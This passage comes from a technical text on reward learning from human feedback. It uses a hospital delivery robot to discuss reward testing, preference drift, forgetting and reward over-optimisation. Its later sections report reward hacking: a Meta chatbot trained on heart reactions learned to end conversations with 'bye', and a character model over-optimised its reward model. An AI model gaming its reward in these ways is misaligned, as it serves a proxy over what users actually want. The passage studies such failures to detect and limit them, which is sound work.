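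Changed scores don't always lead to bad behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues put goal blocks in both corners of their grid world, the reward model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 everywhere else. The numbers were wrong, but reaching a goal still scored highest, and an agent trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. In Seaquest without the score display, an agent trained on the noisy reward earned 540 points, and one trained on the true reward earned 934. With the display, the figures were 712 and 1,746. A surprising score is therefore a reason to train an agent in the changed environment before rejecting the reward.

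Passing a test shows only that the learned reward survives the changes someone thought to try. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. Their reward model gives reward whenever no block is visible, so an agent trained on it would go straight to that object and get a true reward of 0. The test with two goals did not reveal this problem.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

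Training an agent for every test takes a lot of computing. EPIC, which stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, compares two reward functions without training anything. It first removes differences due to potential-based shaping, then differences of scale, and measures what remains over a chosen set of situations. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards, the distance is

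$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

A distance of 0 means the adjusted rewards match, about 0.71 means they are uncorrelated, and 1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The result of such a test depends heavily on which situations are used. Tien and colleagues measured how far a small and a large reward model were from the true reward. The large model was closer in situations from the training clips (0.21 against 0.23), but further away in situations that agents reached after training on the rewards (0.71 against 0.60). Measuring only the first distance would have led to choosing the wrong model. Similarly, a reward model trained on noisy answers looked better than one trained on perfect answers in the first set of situations, but worse in the second.

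A small distance between the learned reward and the true reward is good evidence only for situations like those where it was measured. A larger distance doesn't always lead to worse performance. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, the distance began to rise after 400,000 steps of training, but newly trained agents performed no worse.

EPIC is mainly a research tool because it needs a true reward to compare against, which the hospital doesn't have. The hospital could still use it to measure the distance between two learned rewards, such as one fitted to the day staff's answers and one to the night staff's, using situations from the new building. A large distance would mean that at least one of the rewards is unreliable there, or that the two groups want different things. Even if the distance is small, both rewards could contain the same mistake, such as rewarding use of the lift.

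People therefore have to do the last check. The hospital can train a new robot on the frozen reward in a simulation of the new building, then show staff its complete deliveries alongside some ordinary ones. If staff dislike the deliveries that the reward model scores highest, the reward has failed in the new building, and their answers are the first data for correcting it.

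## Updating the reward after drift

In January, 80 of 100 hospital staff preferred the delivery robot's trips by route A to those by route B, and the hospital has used the fitted penalty of 3.39 points per close pass ever since. In December, it shows 20 people recent trips by both routes, and only 6 prefer route A. If the share were still 80%, a result this low would occur about twice in a million tries, so chance is an implausible explanation. But the hospital can't tell from the 20 answers whether staff preferences have changed, the deliveries have changed, or it asked different people.

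### Finding out what changed

A new emergency department could produce these answers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose each minute of delay loses 1 point on a routine delivery and 2.5 points on an urgent one, while a close pass loses 3.39 points on either. Route A takes two minutes longer but avoids a close pass, so its lead is $3.39 - 2 = 1.39$ points on routine deliveries and $3.39 - 5 = -1.61$ points on urgent ones. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 80% of people choose A for a routine delivery and 17% for an urgent one. If four-fifths of the December trips were urgent, about 29% of the answers should favour A, which is close to the 6 out of 20 (30%) that did.

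A reward that takes urgency as an input would need no update here, as long as the January comparisons included some urgent deliveries. If the reward ignores urgency, it can't fit both kinds of delivery, and refitting it to the December answers would send routine deliveries through the crowded corridor too.

Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*, use the time of the week as such an input. In their data from New York, people check in at offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings, at gyms and churches on weekend mornings, and at bars or at home in the evening. They divide the week into 35 periods, five per day, and train a network that turns each period $p$ into a matrix $\Theta_p$. The predicted reward for recommending item $a$ to user $u$ is

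$$r(u, a, p) = c_a^\top\, \Theta_p\, c_u,$$

where $c_a$ and $c_u$ list the features of the item and the user. The system earned more reward than existing methods in their tests. On a Saturday morning, last Saturday's clicks are a better guide than Friday's, so a method that simply trusts the newest data would learn the wrong thing.

The hospital can separate the possible explanations by varying who answers and which clips they see. The January clips are useful because the circumstances in them can't change.

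| Test in December | If circumstances changed | If wishes changed | If only the labellers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's staff judge the January clips again | Same answers as in January | Shift towards B | Same answers as in January |
| New staff judge the January clips | Same answers as in January | Shift towards B | Shift towards B |
| January's staff judge the December clips | Shift towards B | Shift towards B | Same answers as in January |

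People also contradict themselves when nothing has changed, so the direction of the switches matters more than their number. Suppose each person picks A with an 80% chance every time. When the hospital repeats the question, 16 of the 80 people who chose A switch to B, and 16 of the 20 who chose B switch to A. The two flows cancel. If the chance of picking A has fallen to 30%, then 56 people switch to B and only 6 switch to A. This gives a simple way to answer the question in the title of *Moral Change or Noise?*

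If only the labellers have changed, the hospital can keep its reward unless the new group represents people the old group left out. In that case, the hospital faces a separate question about whose wishes should count.

Judges can also become stricter without changing their order of preference. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and either pick the better one or call both bad. It analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models with fixed versions, so the models couldn't have got worse. People's absolute verdicts drifted in the same way for all the models, while their comparisons between models held steady. Falling satisfaction scores alone are therefore a weak reason to refit a reward. The hospital should first check whether the comparisons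 have changed.

### Giving recent answers more weight

From here on, suppose the tests show that wishes have changed. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model lets the reward depend on the time $t$ at which a person answers:

$$P_t(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(R_t(A) - R_t(B)\right).$$

The robot needs today's reward, but most of the answers describe earlier ones. A common compromise is to fit today's reward to all the answers and count the older ones less. If comparison $i$ is $k_i$ time steps old, with preferred clip $w_i$ and rejected clip $l_i$, the loss is

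$$-\sum_i \gamma^{k_i} \log \sigma\left(\hat R(w_i) - \hat R(l_i)\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts old answers, and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ that discounted later rewards in the formula for the return. With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, an answer loses half its weight in about 13 weeks and nine-tenths of it in 45 weeks.

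If the hospital simply pools its answers, $80 + 6 = 86$ of 120 favour route A, or 71.7%, and the robot stays on A. If it gives each January answer a weight of 0.1, the share becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 80 + 6}{0.1 \times 100 + 20} = \frac{14}{30} = 46.7\%,$$

and the robot switches to B.

The weighting also leaves the hospital with less data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

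$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{30^2}{100 \times 0.1^2 + 20 \times 1^2} = \frac{900}{21} \approx 43,$$

where $w_i$ is now the weight of answer $i$. The hospital has 120 answers but only the precision of 43.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much people's wishes have changed. The last two columns below give the typical error in the estimated share, combining the bias from stale answers with random noise. One column assumes that 30% of staff would now choose A, and the other assumes 70%.

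| Weight of January answers | Share for A | Fitted penalty | Effective sample | Typical error if the share is now 30% | Typical error if the share is now 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 2.93 | 120 | 42 points | 9 points |
| 0.1 | 46.7% | 1.87 | 43 | 18 points | 8 points |
| 0 | 30.0% | 1.15 | 20 | 10 points | 10 points |

The hospital does best to drop the January answers after a large change. After a small change, they are still slightly useful because 20 answers alone are so noisy. The weight of 0.1 gives the right route in this example, but the penalty of 1.87 still mixes old and new wishes. A detour that adds a minute and a half to avoid a close pass would look worthwhile at 1.87 but wasteful at 1.15.

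Collecting more fresh answers is better than any choice of weight. With 80 more, the hospital could ignore the January answers and have a typical error of about 5 points. Each comparison takes only a few seconds, so collecting them would take little time.

Another option is a sliding window, which gives full weight to answers from the last few months and none to anything older. This removes stale answers, but it can also remove all the evidence about rare situations. If the only clips of the robot blocking a bed in an emergency are a year old, a six-month window leaves the reward model with no evidence about that situation. Discounting keeps the old answers, but at a weight so low that a few careless recent ones could outweigh them.

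### NS-DPO and its tests

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the discounted loss to language models. Its method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by $\gamma^{k_i}$. Ordinary DPO treats a change in preference as labelling noise, so if most of the data predates the change, it learns the old preference.

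The paper also bounds how much expected reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for today's preferences. The proof covers policies that depend on $d$ numerical features in a simple log-linear way, and it assumes that:

- the features and the policy's parameters have bounded size, and each optimal policy corresponds to one set of parameters
- the total movement of the ideal parameters over the $T$ time steps is at most a known number $B_T$
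- the responses in the data vary enough to provide information about every feature
- every time step contributes a roughly similar number of comparisons.

For $n$ comparisons, the bound is then of order

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\; n^{-1/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as much drift doubles it, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. If wishes drift at a steady rate forever, $B_T$ grows as fast as $n$ and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. It is therefore mainly informative when the total drift is limited, as in a single change of policy or fashion.

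The error has one part from learning with limited data and another from tracking a moving target, which is the hospital's trade between noise and staleness again. The proof balances them by setting

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}},$$

so more drift calls for faster discounting. Nobody knows $B_T$ in practice, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

Son and colleagues' simplest test used simulated preferences with 8 parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true parameters rotated during the middle third of the time steps and stayed fixed otherwise. NS-DPO and DPO with a sliding window both predicted the final preferences much better than ordinary DPO. The window method was about as accurate as NS-DPO but needed more training steps, even when its window of 33 time steps matched the final stable period. NS-DPO's final accuracy barely changed as $\gamma$ varied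 between 0.5 and 0.9, because the last third of the data contained hundreds of comparisons that all reflected the current preferences, whereas the hospital has only 20.

In the other tests, Son and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and did not include a sliding window. They measured how often the model ranked held-out pairs of responses correctly.

- **Gradual change of opinion.** They started with survey answers from the United States and blended in those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 time steps. NS-DPO's accuracy was above 60%, against about 55% for methods that ignore time.
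- **Sudden change of judge.** They labelled the early comparisons with one reward model and the later ones with another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the answers, NS-DPO was ahead by as much as 20%. When it reversed 70% of the answers or fewer, the methods did about equally well.
- **No change.** NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO.

They also added the time step to each prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn how preferences depend on time, but this made little difference. The test data came from a time step that never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate, whereas the weekly periods in Shen and colleagues' system repeat.

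All the drift in these tests was artificial. No group of people changed its mind in the data, and an American's answer followed by a German's does not show that anyone's opinion changed. The researchers also spread the same kinds of prompts evenly over time, so only preferences changed with the date. In real data, the users, their requests and the agent's behaviour all change together. In one set of tests, the researchers chose $\gamma$ from the known date of the change, so that answers from before it had at most about 1% of full weight. The results are good evidence that discounting works once someone has established that wishes changed and roughly when, but little evidence about how to establish this.

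NS-DPO also optimizes the policy for people's preferences at the time of training. The policy stays fixed after deployment, so it becomes outdated again if those preferences keep changing.

### Measuring how well an agent keeps up

An agent that updates from feedback always lags behind people's wishes. Researchers measure the loss as regret, the reward an agent misses compared with some benchmark, and the choice of benchmark matters a great deal when wishes change. Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on trip $k$, judged by what people want at the time, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy that the robot uses on that trip. Then

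$$\text{static regret} = \max_\pi \sum_k V_k(\pi) - \sum_k V_k(\pi_k),$$

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_k \left[\max_\pi V_k(\pi) - V_k(\pi_k)\right].$$

Static regret compares the robot with the best single policy for the whole period, while dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each trip.

Suppose the true penalty is 5 points for the first 100 trips and 1 point for the next 100. Route A is better by 3 points per trip in the first half, and route B is better by 1 point per trip in the second. A robot that always takes A scores 100 points less than one that switches to B halfway, so its dynamic regret is 100. Its static regret is 0, even though it took the worse route on half its trips, because always taking B would have scored lower.

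*ANACONDA* (2022) makes the same point about dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and is told only which one wins. If one option is best for the first half and another for the second, a learner that never changes its choice has dynamic regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) study this measure in reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a person who teaches a robot with rewards that depend on its progress and how quickly it is improving. Their algorithm resets its policy at regular intervals so that old rewards stop influencing it. However, it needs the complete reward function after every episode, which is far more information than a comparison provides.

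*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) bounds the dynamic regret of learning from pairwise comparisons. With $K$ options, $T$ rounds and $S$ effective switches in people's preferences, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, up to logarithmic factors. For three routes and four switches, $\sqrt{SKT}$ is about 350 over 10,000 comparisons, or 0.035 per comparison. Over 100 comparisons it is about 35, or 0.35 per comparison, which guarantees very little. Another bound depends on the total amount of variation in preferences, so it also covers gradual drift.

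Many settings of a robot are continuous, such as the speed at which it passes people. Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, show how to adjust them with one comparison per round:

1. Start from the current setting $x$, pick a random direction $U$ of length 1, and try both $x + \delta U$ and $x - \delta U$. If the robot passes people at 0.5 metres per second and $\delta$ is 0.1, this means trying 0.6 and 0.4.
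2. Ask which is better. Record $o = 1$ if the person prefers $x + \delta U$ and $o = -1$ otherwise.
3. Estimate the slope of people's dissatisfaction as $\hat g = -\frac{d}{2\kappa\delta}\, o\, U$, where $d$ is the number of settings and $\kappa$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to small differences. Then take a small step downhill, towards the option the person preferred.

A small $\delta$ makes the two options almost identical, so answers are close to random and the estimate is very noisy. If $\delta$ is large, answers are less informative about the slope at the current setting, and people have to put up with worse options during the test.

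The size of the step involves another compromise, since large steps follow drift quickly and small ones average out noise. The algorithm runs several copies with different step sizes and relies more on those that have done well. All of them learn from the same comparison, so this takes no extra answers, and nobody has to know the amount of drift in advance. If the ideal setting moves a total distance of $P_T$ within a range of width $D$, dynamic regret is of order

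$$T^{3/4}\sqrt{1 + P_T/D}.$$

After 10,000 comparisons with no drift, the average regret per round is of order $T^{-1/4} = 0.1$, ignoring constants that depend on the problem. If the ideal setting has crossed its whole range three times, the figure doubles to 0.2. If it has crossed the range 100 times, the regret is about 1 and the guarantee is of little use. An agent can therefore keep up with wishes that change slowly compared with the supply of new comparisons, but the theory guarantees little when they change faster.

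Lu and colleagues also prove a bound for adaptive regret, which compares the agent with the best fixed setting over any stretch of time. The robot that took route A throughout would have high adaptive regret, because it does badly when the second 100 trips are considered separately.

The proofs assume that $\kappa$ is known and that dissatisfaction is convex, which rules out two separate good settings with a bad one between them. They also assume that the agent's actions don't affect the sequence of changing wishes, so they don't cover people whose preferences the agent has changed.

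### Rewards that switch back and forth

Some changes are temporary. After the robot bumps into someone, staff may want it to keep its distance for the rest of the shift, and then care more about speed again. Discounting older feedback works badly in this case. A low $\gamma$ means the reward model loses the usual preferences during each such shift and has to relearn them, while a high $\gamma$ means it averages the two sets of preferences.

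Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, models people who switch between several rewards, with driving as the example. A calm driver lets an aggressive car merge in front and gets frustrated. When a similar situation comes up later, the driver prefers to close the gap. A model with one reward treats the contradiction as noise, whereas Bıyık's model gives each mood $m$ its own reward $R_m$ and also learns what makes a person change mood. After the person sees a stretch of driving $\xi$, the probability of moving from mood $m$ to mood $m'$ is

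$$P(m' \mid m, \xi) \propto G_{mm'}\, \exp\left(U_{m'}(\xi)\right).$$

The designer supplies $G_{mm'}$, which describes how natural the move from mood $m$ to mood $m'$ is in general. The learned function $U_{m'}$ measures how useful mood $m'$ seems after what just happened. For example, a driver who has just been cut off might think an aggressive driver would have left no room.

A single comparison gives little information about such transitions, so each of Bıyık's questions has three linked parts. The person watches a clip that may set a mood, chooses between two continuations, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked.

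Once a system has learned the penalty for each mood, it can respond quickly when the mood switches. Suppose hospital staff are either calm, with a penalty of 1 point per close pass, or wary, with a penalty of 5. Calm staff choose route A 27% of the time and wary staff 95% of the time. If both moods are equally likely at first, one answer in favour of A raises the probability of the wary mood to 78%, and a second raises it to 93%. Estimating a new penalty from scratch would take dozens of answers.

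In simulations with two moods, the method recovered both rewards even when the simulated drivers made random errors. It learned the more frequent mood faster and the transitions more slowly. A study with 10 people didn't establish that people switch between moods. They gave the highest ratings to driving based on the learned rewards, but each person's two rewards were nearly the same, differing by 6% to 12% on average driving. Bıyık suggests that legal driving leaves little room for differences and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. A hospital should look for repeated reversals in its own data before adopting a model this complicated, because a second mood can always fit some of the noise.

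*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a more flexible approach for language models. The reward model takes a few of a person's recent answers as input and adapts without retraining, so a set of rewards doesn't have to be specified in advance. The paper proves that adding response times can make a reward identifiable when choices alone don't determine it. This is useful after drift, when there are few new answers and each needs to provide as much information as possible.

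### Keeping what hasn't changed

Once the hospital has a new reward, it has to retrain the robot without damaging the rest of its behaviour. Staff who now accept close passes still don't want the robot to block beds. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one goal and then on another, and tested how well it retained the first. The margin is how much more strongly the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the original model did. Accuracy is the share of response pairs with a positive margin, so 50% means no overall improvement on the original model.

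| Dataset | First goal, then second | Margin on the first goal | Accuracy on the first goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
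| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |

Forgetting was common but far from universal. Harmlessness persisted when the data gave a strong signal for it, and instruction following improved during training on honesty, probably because similar answers satisfy both goals. In the fifth row, the average margin on helpfulness nearly doubled while accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. A few pairs with large gains can hide many small losses in an average, so the hospital should check individual cases after an update.

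The gradients for the two goals were almost at right angles in every setting, so the second round of training didn't push directly against the first. Bhandari and colleagues list several indirect explanations, including that the model no longer sees examples of the first goal. If that is the main cause, mixing still-valid old comparisons into each update should help. These are single runs on one model. People's wishes didn't change in any of them, so the runs show what an update can do to preferences that people still hold.

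The training method also affects how well a model keeps its older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions or use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. Both methods could reach similar performance on the new task, but reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most severely after training on mathematics.

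The amount of forgetting depended on how far the policy had moved, measured by the KL divergence between the starting policy $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi$ on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\right].$$

A curve based on the KL divergence from the starting policy explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits, and 71% in the language models. The small experiment also shows why reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in how much forgetting they cause. The network had to name any even digit for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies were perfect. Reinforcement learning reinforces correct answers that the network already tends to give, so it ends up at a perfect policy close to the starting point. Supervised fine-tuning may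 train the network toward a distant one, for example if the labels call every even digit 0. When the researchers chose labels that minimized the KL divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

In a further test on science questions, reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full version, so learning from mistakes was not the reason for the advantage. Training with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses stored pairs of good and bad answers, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. These results favour collecting fresh comparisons of the agent's current behaviour and training online over running DPO on a file of other models' answers. But the advantage may be different with a reward model that people keep revising, because the rewards in these experiments came from automatic checks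 of success. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test the largest models.

The hospital can measure the KL divergence during an update without testing every old skill. If several retrained robots satisfy the new comparisons equally well, the hospital should prefer the one with the smallest divergence, then test how it handles beds, doors and anything else where a mistake would be serious.

Some updates don't require retraining. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps an explicit memory of a user's preferences and consults it before acting. When the user's favourite drink changes, the agent replaces that entry and leaves the others alone. This works for preferences that fit in a short note. The hospital can also avoid retraining if it kept its reward as the formula $-\text{minutes} - c \times \text{close passes}$ and the robot uses that formula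 to plan its routes. When the hospital changes $c$ from 3.39 to 1.15, the robot will switch to route B on its next trip and keep everything else it has learned.

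## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

However carefully the hospital fits its reward, some scores will be wrong, and training favours high scores whether or not they are right. Suppose the delivery robot can choose among 10 routes that are all truly worth −6, and the reward model's score for each route has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring route will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 100 routes, it will look about 2.5 points better.

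Searching harder doesn't help in this example, because all the routes are equally good. In practice it can also make the agent worse, so the hospital has to decide how far to train the robot on a reward it knows is imperfect.

### How the true score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the foundational measurements of over-optimisation. Because human judgements would have cost too much, the researchers replaced them with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

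They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the model itself never changes. In both cases they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling this is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

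$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later.

In an invented case of best-of-$n$ sampling, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, so that the gold score is $d(1 - 0.25d)$. Its slope is $1 - 0.5d$, so it peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and is back to 0 at $d = 4$. Suppose also that the proxy score equals $d$, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

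| Responses to choose from | Proxy score ($d$) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score doesn't show where the peak is. Based on the table, best-of-$n$ sampling also seems fairly safe at ordinary values of $n$, since few people generate 60,000 responses to one question.

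Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero 2.7 times as far out, compared with twice as far for best-of-$n$ sampling. It also needs much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably inaccurate close to the starting policy.

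Random error alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with a third of the gold score's variance. The gold score would then rise, on average, by three-quarters as much as the proxy, and would never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to policy shift. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy rewards length even where extra length no longer helps.

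Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the best-of-$n$ formula, halving $\beta$ doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the results, even though going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

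Gao and colleagues acknowledge that tests with a gold reward model do not capture the over-optimisation that occurs when people's labels differ from what they want.

### What later work changed

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but didn't stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

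Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much further a policy can safely move when its reward model has more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The argument treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws, where each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average, so no method can use the comparisons to gain more than that. Moving the policy by $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The smaller limit applies, so letting $K$ grow faster than $\log M$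 adds risk without increasing the possible gain.

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so the KL budget should only about double, and the achievable gain rises by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80% for $\sqrt{M}$. The logarithm is well supported, but the square root is less certain. The researchers selected or reweighted stored responses and didn't train a policy. The formula also leaves out constants that depend on the task, so it is more useful for deciding how much to raise a KL budget than for setting the first one.

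Refitting the reward model between rounds of training should delay the peak. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Each extra round adds less, since $\log k$ is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from its original version each round, the score after four rounds stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, as the formula would suggest, and a little over-optimisation remained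 in every design they tested.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, clearly better than using only the newest. This takes more computing with each round, and Huang and colleagues consider retraining the whole reward model every time too computationally demanding. Restarting the policy from its original version was most reliable. Policies that carried on from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

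This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' results, where much of the gain came from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. The results may differ because Ackermann and colleagues' policies were still good at the end of each round, whereas Wolf and colleagues' had already over-optimised the reward. A team that can't tell which situation it is in should restart from the original policy.

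### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart (a "love" reaction). *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used these reactions as a reward. Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and fitted a reward model to predict the hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

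They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In every version, they gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
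| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. About 2,100 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye".

Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

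The reward model predicted hearts correctly, and they did become more common. The mistake was treating a heart as a sign of a good reply, which experiments with a gold reward model can't reveal. The correlation of 0.95 didn't reveal it either, because it was measured on chatbots that hadn't been trained to collect hearts.

Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they read replies from the version with a weight of 0.1, even though its rate of "bye" had already nearly tripled. Counting simple features of the replies gave an earlier warning than reading them. They also used a KL penalty throughout, which didn't prevent the goodbyes.

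### Version 12 of CharacterFlywheel

Meta also runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging. Before each release, the team checked how often the reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old one's. They then tested the new version on users for a week and measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth reflects how regularly people use the characters, and depth reflects how much those who use them engage.

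Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of comparisons judged by the reward model. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the live test, version 12 raised breadth by 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%. Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12.

Afterwards, Nie and colleagues set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. They also treat a wide gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. The next three versions stayed below the ceiling, and engagement rose again. Treating a suspiciously high win rate as a warning is sensible, but the 65% figure is based mainly on one failure. The team also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce emojis, so the ceiling may not be the only reason engagement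 rose. Engagement is itself a proxy, since people can spend a long time on something they would rather use less.

The team had also fitted models to users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation. They found four biases that make these signals easy to exploit in reinforcement learning:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows it. A model of thumbs-ups therefore favours long answers over questions. (Cursor's coding agent had the opposite incentive and asked too many.)
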